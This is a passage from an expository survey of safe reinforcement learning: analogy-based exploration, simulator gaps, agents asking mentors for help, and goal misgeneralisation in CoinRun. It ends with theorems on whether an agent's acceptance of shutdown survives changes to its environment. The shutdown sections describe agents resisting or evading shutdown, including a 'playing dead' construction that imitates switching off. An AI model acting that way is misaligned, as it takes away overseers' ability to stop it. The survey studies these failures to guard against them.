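With everything else fixed, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the bound, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by about eight. $\Delta$ doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that closer analogies make learning faster. But the agent can't reach the goal unless the actions on some route have close enough counterparts that it can practise safely.

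The safety part of the guarantee depends on the initial safe set, the analogy map, $\Delta$ and $\tau$ all being correct. The probability $1-\delta$ accounts only for the chance that the practice data are misleading. If the designer forgets to account for wind, a smaller $\delta$ does not protect against that mistake.

In simulated tests, including a platform game called Discrete Platformer, Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with MBIE, which has no safety restriction, and with Safe R-Max, a safety-restricted version of an older exploration algorithm. ASE never entered an unsafe state, and it took far fewer suboptimal actions than the other safe algorithms. The second result is more informative because it is evidence that directing practice towards the goal saves time. The safety result is roughly what the theorem predicts when the analogies are correct. Correct analogies are much easier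 to write down for a game than for a rope in the wind.

### Why the agent can't check the analogy

A designer who set $\Delta$ too high would soon notice, because the agent would not leave its practice area, but a $\Delta$ set too low gives no such warning. As with SafeOpt's $L$, measuring the true value would require trying the dangerous action, which ASE does not allow until it has inferred from the analogy that the action is safe.

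The agent can compare two practice ropes with each other. If the designer's $\Delta$ for that pair were too low, that would be a good reason to distrust the designer's other values of $\Delta$. But agreement between two sheltered ropes is almost no evidence about wind. The designer could do better by measuring the wind at the top of the buildings or putting the practice rope somewhere exposed, but both require the designer to think of wind first.

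Some later theory also assumes that the correspondences are known beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) mainly studies how known symmetries between states and actions can reduce the data an agent needs. Other researchers have tried to learn the correspondences, or to estimate the gap between practice and reality.

### Estimating the gap from simulators

Most robots that practise do so in a simulator, which plays the part of the low rope. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, study robots that must be safe the first time they act outside it. Their notion of safety is looser than ASE's: the robot's expected total cost, for example from collisions, must stay within a budget. They prove that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus the average over the robot's simulated behaviour of

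$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $D$ is a distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and what really follows, and $L_C$ is a Lipschitz constant for the expected future cost. $D$ has much the same job as $\Delta$. The fraction in front can make small errors expensive: with $\gamma=0.99$ it equals 99 times $L_C$.

Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real robot. Instead, As and colleagues run several simulators with different physical properties, such as friction, and measure how much their predictions differ. During training they add a penalty to the cost wherever the difference is large, so the robot learns to avoid movements whose outcomes the simulators don't predict consistently.

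The real-world tests used a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and a four-legged walking robot, with ten. The usual method, which trains across varied simulators without the penalty, met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. The penalised version met the limit on both. On the walking robot, it completed every trial without a fall, while a rival method designed for robustness followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others.

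Disagreement among simulators is still only an indirect measure of their mismatch with reality. If none of them includes wind, they can all agree on the same wrong prediction. The proof deals with this by assuming that the mismatch is bounded and that the user has chosen a large enough multiplier for the penalty. There is some evidence that the method tolerates omissions. When it was trained in one race-car simulator and tested in another that included effects missing from the first, it was the only method compared that met the limit. Extra caution about uncertain movements probably gives some protection against problems that nobody modelled, but how much depends on the problem.

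### Learning what corresponds to what

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) replaces the designer's map with a learned one. Before the main training, a neural network learns to turn observations into points so that safe and unsafe states lie apart. The agent judges its current state by comparing that state's point with a sample of stored points. If the state looks unsafe, the agent checks the proposed action and substitutes a safer one when necessary. But the network needs examples of unsafe states to learn to separate them, and nobody wants to collect those examples on the high rope.

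A language model can suggest a correspondence without any such examples. *ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) starts with an agent that has learned one task, such as picking up a blue box, and gives it another, such as picking up a yellow toy duck. A language model rewrites the description of the scene so that the duck becomes a blue box. An image-generating network redraws the scene to match, and the agent applies its old policy to the redrawn scene.

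One test involved fragile objects, with light objects breaking under less force than heavy ones. The agent had learned to lift light circles and heavy squares, and then had to lift heavy circles and light squares. Matching the new objects to the old ones by shape would be a mistake, since the force that suits a heavy square would break a light one. The original policy lifted 2.8 objects out of 10 on average and broke 4.6. When the language model matched the objects using a written description of how fragility works, the agent lifted 9.6 and broke 0.4. After full retraining on the new objects, it lifted 9.8 and broke none.

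This is impressive for a policy that needed no new practice. But 0.4 broken objects in 10 is a failure rate of 4%, the same as the walker's in the wind. Unlike ASE, the agent acts on the match without first establishing that doing so is safe.

Palattuparambil and colleagues prove an error bound. They call two tasks analogous if some map between their objects preserves every reward and every outcome probability exactly, which for the probabilities amounts to $\Delta=0$. If such a map exists and the redrawn scene is always within $\epsilon$ of the ideal one, the loss in expected reward is at most $2L_{TV}Q_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. $L_{TV}$ limits how quickly the policy's choice of action changes with the scene, and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest size of the expected future reward. The bound doesn't apply if the tasks have no exact analogy, and $\epsilon$ may be large if the language model picks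 the wrong counterpart. Palattuparambil and colleagues warn that a wrong match could make the agent act against its user's goals, and they want ways to verify matches before anyone uses the method where mistakes are dangerous.

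## Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar

Tests in a safe setting can miss dangers that appear only in a new situation, but someone with experience of that situation could warn the agent about them. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can consult such a person, called a mentor. Their examples include a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in a self-driving car. Unlike SafeOpt and ASE, the agent has no initial safe set. It asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar states and reuses the answers in similar ones.

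### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from. One leads to Heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it gets 0, and it can't leave either place. An agent that learns only by trying things has no evidence about which action is which until it has chosen, and by then it can't switch. If it picks the first action with probability $p$, it ends up in Hell with probability $p$ when the first action is the bad one and $1-p$ when the second is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no way of choosing is reliable in both cases.

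Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone resets it. Another approach is to judge the agent only against what was still achievable after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with the mentor, starting both from the same state and running each for $T$ steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is $T-1$.

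The goal is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$. The agent would then do nearly as well as the mentor on average while asking less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee would be worth little if the mentor were careless.

### Local generalization

To ask less often, the agent has to reuse answers. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the action the mentor would take in state $s$, and let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$. A catastrophe here is any error that nobody can repair. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some number $L$ and every pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

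$$\bigl|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

This property is called *local generalization*. When the agent is in $s$, the inequality limits how much its safety can change if it takes the mentor's action for $s'$ instead of the one for $s$. With $L=0.5$ and a distance of 0.01 between $s$ and $s'$, taking the action for $s'$ can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005.

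Both terms concern the same state, so the assumption doesn't require $s$ and $s'$ to be equally dangerous. The hospital robot may be more likely to hit someone on a slightly damp floor than on a dry one. If the mentor would brake on both, the left side is zero and the inequality holds. But if the floor is so wet that the mentor would swerve instead, a distance that ignores wetness causes the same problem as in the mopped corridor.

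*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that local generalization follows from Lipschitz continuity if the mentor always takes the safest action, although the Lipschitz constant $L$ doubles. The paper also shows why the agent needs an assumption like this. In its example, states are random points on a line divided into many short sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one hidden section and action 0 everywhere else, and choosing differently from the mentor is always catastrophic.

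Suppose there are 30,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent has at most a 1 in 30 chance of ever asking about the hidden section, but about 33 of its steps will fall there. If it always takes action 0 when it doesn't ask, it fails on those steps. If it tries action 1 somewhere, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section. As $T$ grows, any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$ becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never causes one.

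Local generalization isn't enough either. In a second example, the right action can change from one section to the next, and a wrong action is only slightly dangerous. With 30,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action has, on average, about a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps is about 2%. So the theory also has to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

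### How the agent decides whether to ask

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action at each step, and it checks the proposal against the mentor's earlier answers:

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through its stored answers for states in which the mentor took that same action, and finds the nearest one.
3. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
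4. If it is further away, or there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.

Step 2 is restricted to the same action because the mentor turning left in an almost identical state is little evidence that going straight is safe in the current one. When the stored action matches the proposal, local generalization applies directly, and a wrong proposal reduces safety by at most $L\varepsilon$.

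The agent never stores actions it took without asking, so it can't gradually move away from the mentor's advice by basing each guess on the last.

The learning algorithm also needs feedback, so the agent asks extra questions at random times, even in familiar states. In one version, the algorithm keeps many candidate policies and lowers the weight of any that don't match the mentor's answer. This limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits their severity.

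### The theorem and the cost of dimension

Let $n$ be the number of coordinates that describe a state. Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and prove that

$$\text{regret}\in O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Bigl(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\Bigr)\right),$$

$$\text{questions}\in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Bigl(d+\frac1\sigma+\mathbb E[D^n]\Bigr)\right).$$

The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors. The VC dimension $d$ measures how varied the candidate policies are, and the mentor's policy must be one of them. $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1 and is small if the environment can concentrate on a few difficult states. $D$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent encounters. A second version of the theorem holds even for the worst possible states, but it restricts the policies more tightly.

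Because the exponent is below 1, regret per step and questions per step both approach zero. In the proof, an irreparable error can lose the agent up to all of its remaining reward. If the agent's total extra chance of such an error is $r$, its regret is therefore at most about $rT$, and the proof shows that $r$ shrinks as $T$ grows.

How fast this happens depends heavily on $n$. The table leaves out constants and the factors in brackets.

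| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ for a million steps | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Query term for a million steps | 100,000 | 534,000 |
| Steps before the query term is 10% of all steps | 1 million | $10^{22}$ |

In 10 dimensions, the agent asks for help on more than half of its steps and still accepts matches 28 times further away. It can't keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, because covering a region one unit wide at that spacing takes about $100^2=10{,}000$ answers in 2 dimensions and $100^{10}=10^{20}$ in 10.

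The factor $D^n$ can make the bound on questions much larger. If the states spread over a distance of 2, the factor is 4 in 2 dimensions and 1,024 in 10. In 10 dimensions, the bound is then hundreds of times larger than the number of steps, so it would allow a question at every step. Even a small colour image has thousands of dimensions.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely better than linear when $n$ is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. The result is still valuable because it proves that an agent can learn to act alone in an environment with irreparable errors and infinitely many states. They say earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finite sets of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every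 state.

A mentor may not be available. Plaut describes 2026 work with Sarah Liaw on an agent that can fall back on a safe action, such as doing nothing, which earns a reward of zero. The agent treats one point as completely familiar and measures unfamiliarity as distance from that point. It tries its learned policy in nearby regions, stops using the policy where the results are bad, and always takes the safe action in distant regions. Plaut and Liaw prove that regret per step approaches zero if rewards change gradually with distance and the states are independent draws from one distribution. This agent does make mistakes, and it relies on the distance measure to keep them tolerable.

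### Spots on an X-ray

The theorem requires local generalization to hold for some *encoding*, the list of numbers that represents a state. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on two X-rays. If the spots are otherwise alike, the cancer risk is probably similar, and advice about one should be useful for the other. But if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that records size in millimetres would place two very different cases close together. They reply that a better encoding would represent the two cases as dissimilar.

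Suppose the doctor ignores spots up to 3 mm and orders a biopsy for larger ones, and that ignoring a larger spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.3. For spots of 3 and 3.1 mm, the inequality requires an $L$ of at least 3 per millimetre. For spots of 3 and 3.001 mm it requires at least 300, and the required $L$ grows without limit as the larger spot's size approaches 3 mm. A designer could fix this by adding a coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. Any two spots on opposite sides of the threshold are then at least 1 apart, and $L=0.3$ is enough. But the designer has to know about the threshold already, and the agent was supposed to learn thresholds like this from the doctor.

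In Plaut and colleagues' approach, the agent needs only a *nearest-neighbour oracle*, a device that reports how far the current state is from the closest state in a given set. It doesn't have to be given the encoding or $L$. They argue that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding, though far from trivial.

A device could indeed report distances without anyone writing down the coordinates. But the distances must still come from an encoding that satisfies local generalization, and the mere existence of one is a very weak condition. Any encoding can be made to satisfy it by adding the mentor's own action as a coordinate, with 0 for "ignore" and 1 for "biopsy". Two states with the same action satisfy the inequality automatically, and two states with different actions are at least 1 apart, so $L=1$ always works. With this encoding, the agent would survive even the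 example of the hidden section. As soon as the agent entered the section and proposed the usual action, the oracle would report a distance of at least 1 from every state where that action had been right. This report would give the agent exactly the information that the impossibility proof assumes it can't have, and the agent would ask for help.

So the difficulty is now in the oracle instead of the encoding. Suppose a hospital's oracle compares spots by size in millimetres and nine other measurements. After a doctor has ignored a 3 mm spot, the agent sees a 3.1 mm spot that matches it in the other nine. The distance is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.28 for a million steps in 10 dimensions. If the learning algorithm proposes ignoring the spot, the agent does so without asking. In 2 dimensions, it would ask about a 3.1 mm spot but not a 3.005 mm one. Units also matter, because the threshold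 $\varepsilon$ depends only on the number of steps $T$ and the number of dimensions $n$. Changing from millimetres to centimetres makes every difference in size ten times smaller, so the agent asks less often.

Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and note that building one is an open problem. Plaut also asks whether existing detectors in effect calculate distances in a suitable encoding. Experiments with a video game suggest that several do not, at least in that game.

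### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training an agent on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. By the end of training, the agent gets the coin about 95% of the time. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent often runs past it to the wall. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one only during training. The agent still jumps and dodges well, so its skill doesn't reveal the problem.

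Like the robot in the kitchen with the vase, the agent can't tell from its training which outcome people want. It could ask for help if it noticed that something had changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would. They trained a weak agent on the usual levels and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the weak agent on 1,000 of the changed levels. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

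Trinh and colleagues compared several rules for when to ask:

- Five rules used the agent's confidence in its actions, such as the probability of its most likely action or how evenly it spread probability over all of them.
- Two rules used Deep SVDD, a standard novelty detector. It trains a neural network to map familiar inputs to points near a centre, and treats distance from the centre as unfamiliarity. One version looked at the game image and the other at the agent's internal representation of it.
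- A baseline asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step.

They set each threshold using percentiles from the original levels. For example, the agent might ask for help when its confidence was lower than on 80% of training steps. They varied the thresholds and compared the rules at equal rates of asking, so that no rule could score better just because it made the agent ask more often.

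All the rules did better than never asking, but asking at random clearly beat the five confidence rules and roughly matched the two versions of Deep SVDD. With a confidence rule, the agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin and mostly asked after it had reached the wall. A threshold set at a given percentile produced almost exactly that percentage of requests on the changed levels. A less confident agent would have asked more often than in training, so the agent's confidence apparently hardly changed when the coin moved.

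The coin occupies far fewer pixels than the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters. A detector trained on whole images can therefore rate an ordinary level and one with a misplaced coin as similar. Trinh and colleagues think this may explain why Deep SVDD did little better than the confidence rules when it used the raw image. It did better with the agent's internal representation, but its requests for help did not correlate with the coin's appearance.

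To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two more rules directly on the changed levels with access to the expert, which a real developer usually couldn't do. Both did far better than asking at random. The rule that used the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the weak agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second rule mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

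Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. If that is right, no novelty detector built on that representation could detect the coin moving. The evidence is indirect, because a rule might not use information about the coin if ledges were a good enough guide. Training a simple classifier to find the coin from the internal representation would be a more direct test. The explanation is still plausible, because an agent that earns its reward by running to the wall doesn't need to track the coin.

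More varied training can help an agent learn the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread across the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But the designer must already have thought of moving the coin.

### Other games and other detectors

The same pattern appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. Among rules trained with access to the test environments, those that used raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 than those that used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

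A developer has to set the threshold for asking for help before seeing the new environment, which raises another question of similarity. Danesh and colleagues chose the threshold by rehearsing on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent asking for help and the normal agent acting as the expert. This worked well overall, but they had excluded environments where they couldn't make the undertrained agent perform enough like the normal agent would in the new conditions. To check how closely the two matched, they had to know how the normal agent performed in those conditions.

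Plaut reports a follow-up study of CoinRun by Czempin and colleagues (2026). In this version, the expert takes over for the rest of the level after the agent first asks for help. The random baseline determines at the start of each level whether the agent will ask. Deep SVDD and a detector based on an ensemble of models again did no better than the random baseline. The two best methods were a confidence rule, under which the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action was low, and a heuristic under which it asked with a fixed probability at every step.

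The heuristic asks for help at random, without measuring similarity. If the probability of asking is 1% per step, the chance that it has asked is 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. It therefore tends to call the expert in levels that the agent is taking a long time to finish, which are often those where the agent has missed the coin. The new handover rule may also explain why a confidence rule did well this time, because the expert now keeps control and can go back for the coin even when the request comes late, at the wall.

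Plaut points out that the heuristic succeeds only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, a request for help made after a long delay would often come too late. He suggests testing a version of the game in which achieving the wrong goal is fatal.

Novelty detectors can still be useful when an input differs in a way they measure. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, lists a project that added two of them to a guard model, which monitors a language model for harmful content. One measured how far an input was from typical data, adjusted for how much the data normally vary in each direction, and the other measured how badly a model predicted the text. Together they raised the share of problem cases caught from 39% to 45%, which still left most cases undetected but was a larger gain than switching to a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

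## Whether an agent that accepts shutdown still does so in a similar environment

An agent that accepts shutdown might stop doing so when its surroundings change, just as the CoinRun agent stopped pursuing the coin. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) look for conditions under which an agent will keep accepting shutdown. They focus on shutdown because an agent that seeks power for almost any purpose has a reason to stay switched on, and because people can limit the damage from an agent they can still switch off.

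In their model, the agent moves through an MDP that contains a set of safe states, which it can't leave once it enters. The user chooses the safe states, and might include only those in which the agent switched itself off within five minutes, or without first starting other agents elsewhere. The agent counts as safe if it reaches the set. This standard is lenient, because an agent that avoids shutdown for a while and stops later still passes.

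### Measuring the distance between environments

Gunter and colleagues compare environments with a *bisimulation metric*, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004. Computer scientists already called two states bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. That test is all or nothing, so a change of 0.001 in one probability can make two states count as different. The metric replaces it with a distance that grows gradually:

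$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Bigl\{c_R\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+c_T\,W_d\bigl(P(s_1,a),P(s_2,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Two states are close if, for every action, their rewards are close and the states they lead to are close. $R$ is the reward, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over next states. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1 and set how much the present and the future count. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

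Because $d$ appears on both sides of the definition, it is calculated by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The distances converge because $c_T$ is below 1.

Gunter and colleagues use a version published by Song and colleagues in 2016, in which $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong to different MDPs. To get one number for two MDPs, they pair each state with the closest state in the other MDP and take the largest of these distances.

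Suppose the hospital robot has two states, working and off, and a single action, "carry on". Each step of work earns a reward of 1. The robot switches off after each step with probability 0.5 on ward A and 0.4 on ward B. Let $c_R=0.1$ and $c_T=0.9$.

- The two "off" states have the same reward and never change, so their distance is 0.
- Let $y$ be the distance between "off" on A and "working" on B. The rewards differ by 1, and the robot on B keeps working with probability 0.6. So $y=0.1+0.9\times0.6y$, which gives $y\approx0.217$.
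- Let $x$ be the distance between the two "working" states. Their rewards are equal. Of the probability for the next step, 0.5 can stay paired as working on both wards and 0.4 as off on both, which leaves 0.1 that is off on A and working on B. So $x=0.9\,(0.5x+0.1y)$, which gives $x\approx0.036$.

The two wards are therefore 0.036 apart. The robot takes 2 steps on average to switch off on A and 2.5 on B.

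The metric was designed for comparing rewards. Ferns and colleagues prove that $c_R$ times the difference between the best achievable values of two states never exceeds their distance, if $c_T$ is at least the discount factor. The metric can exaggerate differences that don't affect shutdown. If ward B differed from A only in giving half the reward, the distance would be 0.09, although the robot would switch off just as quickly. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on the scale of the rewards.

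### The theorem for near-optimal agents

Gunter and colleagues first consider highly capable agents. A developer may not know exactly what such an agent will do, only that it will earn nearly as much reward as possible. Gunter and colleagues call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if, from every state, its expected reward is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy reaches the safe set in at most $N$ steps on average, whatever the starting state.

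The theorem takes an MDP $M$ that is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe. For some positive number $\delta$, any MDP $M'$ closer to $M$ than $\delta$ is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that every unsafe state in $M'$ is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every safe state. A smaller $\delta$ can make the extra time as short as one likes. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Merge all states of $M$ that are at distance zero from each other. This doesn't change the longest expected time to shutdown.
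2. Choose $\delta$ to be less than half the smallest distance between the merged states. Each state of $M'$ then has exactly one counterpart in $M$.
3. Take any policy that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal in $M'$. Small distances mean small differences in value, so the corresponding policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in $M$ and reaches shutdown within $N$ steps on average.
4. Moving probability between distinct states costs at least about $\sqrt\delta$ per unit, and the total cost is below about $\delta$. The transition probabilities in $M$ and $M'$ can therefore differ by at most about $\sqrt\delta$.
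5. The expected time to shutdown changes continuously with these probabilities, so a small enough $\delta$ keeps the increase below one step.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of $\delta$, which may have to be extremely small. An agent that switches off with probability $p$ at each step takes $1/p$ steps on average. If $N=2$, the probability can fall from 0.5 to 0.33 before the average reaches 3. If $N=1{,}000$, it can fall only from 0.001 to about 0.000999, a drop of about $10^{-6}$, before the average reaches 1,001. Since the proof controls probabilities only to within $\sqrt\delta$, $\delta$ would have to be around $10^{-12}$. The theorem is therefore least useful for agents that run for a long time.

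A larger distance is also hard to interpret. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove an upper bound on the reward an agent loses by using a policy from one MDP in another. The bound includes the largest distance between paired states multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The multiplier is 20 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 200 for $\gamma=0.99$. In their tests on small random MDPs, Song and colleagues' measure failed to bound the loss. This is a reason not to read the raw distance as a safety margin, though it doesn't contradict the shutdown theorem, which is about time, not reward.

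Calculating the distance also takes a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states. For two MDPs with 1,000 states each and 10 actions, the formula that Gunter and colleagues cite gives about $10^{17}$ operations per round. If every action has only one possible outcome, this drops to about $10^7$.

The premise that every near-optimal policy shuts down is also demanding. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. A designer can avoid this by making every reward negative until shutdown and zero afterwards, but the agent then shuts itself down at once and does no work. Adding a $1/N$ chance of shutdown to every step satisfies the definition for any agent, but Gunter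 and colleagues say few people would consider it a solution to AI safety.

### Playing dead

Without the condition that safe states stand apart from unsafe ones, the theorem is false. Gunter and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. They start with a safe MDP that has one shutdown state, where every reward is 0, and change it in three steps:

1. They add a new state, the "playing dead" state.
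2. They redirect every transition into shutdown so that it leads to the new state instead.
3. They give the agent one special action in the new state. It earns a reward of $\delta$, leaves the agent there with probability $1-\delta$, and returns it to some rewarding state with probability $\delta$. Every other action earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is.

Let $D$ be the distance between playing dead and real shutdown, with $c_R=1-\gamma$ and $c_T=\gamma$. The rewards differ by at most $\delta$, and the agent escapes with probability at most $\delta$. With distances capped at 1,

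$$D\le(1-\gamma)\delta+\gamma\bigl[(1-\delta)D+\delta\bigr],\quad\text{so}\quad D\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.0001$, $D$ is less than 0.001, so this change moves ward A as a whole by less than 0.001. Ward B, where the robot takes only half a step longer to switch off, is at a distance of 0.036. But after the change to ward A, the robot never shuts down. It sits still for 10,000 steps on average, goes back to work, and repeats this forever. Reducing $\delta$ can bring the original and changed wards arbitrarily close together, but the expected time to shutdown in the changed ward stays infinite.

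In this construction, no policy could reach real shutdown because step 2 removed every route to it, so the example is partly about a broken off switch. It also works as an example of choice if one action still leads to real shutdown and another, with the same immediate reward, leads to the imitation. An optimal agent will then choose the imitation because it is worth slightly more. Gunter and colleagues compare this with digital organisms that played dead in computer experiments on evolution.

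The separation condition excludes states that convincingly imitate shutdown. To use the theorem, someone has to show that the target environment contains no such state, which tests in the original environment can't do.

Discounting is why the imitation is so close to shutdown. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at less than 0.003% of its full value, so a return to work after 10,000 steps hardly affects the distance. Tao and colleagues name discounting as the main limitation of their metric, and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines versions without it. These are based on a game in which one player picks an action to expose a difference between two states and the other tries to match it, and the distance is the total difference in reward over the whole future.

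With this definition, the "working" states on wards A and B are 0.5 apart, which is exactly the difference in average time to shutdown. Playing dead is infinitely far from real shutdown, because an agent that keeps escaping keeps earning rewards. This looks like a better metric for the purpose, but the shutdown theorem would need a new proof. Distances without discounting can also be infinite, and then they don't help judge how similar two environments are.

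### Distances between a language model's inputs

A language model usually isn't near-optimal for any known reward, so Gunter and colleagues prove a separate theorem for a fixed policy. The actions are the tokens (pieces of text) that the model can emit. Each state includes any facts about the world that the input doesn't reveal, along with an *embedding*, the list of numbers that one of the model's layers produces from the input. Prompts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings.

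Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching shutdown from a given mix of starting states. The agent no longer has to be certain to shut down, which suits language models because they give almost every output some small probability. The new environment has the same states as the old one, but their embeddings have moved a little and the transition probabilities have changed a little. The size of the change is

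$$\|\delta M\|=\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\|\delta S\|+\|\delta T\|.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\|\delta S\|$ is the total distance the embeddings have moved, and $\|\delta T\|$ is the total change in the transition probabilities. The policy's Lipschitz constant, $b$, limits how fast the model's token probabilities can change as an embedding moves.

For a small enough change, the probability of shutdown falls by at most

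$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Bigr)|S_{\text{safe}}|\;\|\delta M\|.$$

$|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. It is roughly the share of unfinished runs that continue another step. When $\lambda$ is larger, the agent runs longer and visits each state more often, so an altered transition has more chances to divert it.

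With one safe state, the multiplier is $10\times11=110$ for $\lambda=0.9$ and 10,100 for $\lambda=0.99$. With 1,000 states (very few for a language model), $b=10$ and unchanged transitions, each embedding can move by only about $2\times10^{-11}$ on average if we want a guarantee that safety falls by no more than one percentage point.

The theorem limits only how fast safety can fall. Safety can rise suddenly, because an agent stuck in an endless loop becomes certain to shut down eventually if each step gains a fixed chance of shutdown, however small. Removing that chance would be disastrous, and the theorem excludes this by covering only changes too small to remove an existing route to shutdown.

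### What a developer would have to check

To use this theorem on a real model, a developer would need to know several things:

- Each input in use must be a slightly moved version of a tested one. The theorem doesn't cover inputs with no tested counterpart.
- The transitions must be almost the same, which depends on how users and software tools respond to the model.
- Someone must estimate $\lambda$. Gunter and colleagues suggest running the model many times in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see how often and how quickly it shuts down.
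- The bound $b$ must hold throughout the region that contains the embeddings, including between the tested inputs.

Gunter and colleagues consider the last condition strong, but say that language models satisfy it and that the maximum gradient is efficient to compute. This seems too optimistic. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and that controlling it is particularly difficult for transformers, the usual design for language models.

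In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with a provable limit on the Lipschitz constant. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the limit to $10^{264}$. With $b$ that large, the theorem would allow essentially no movement.

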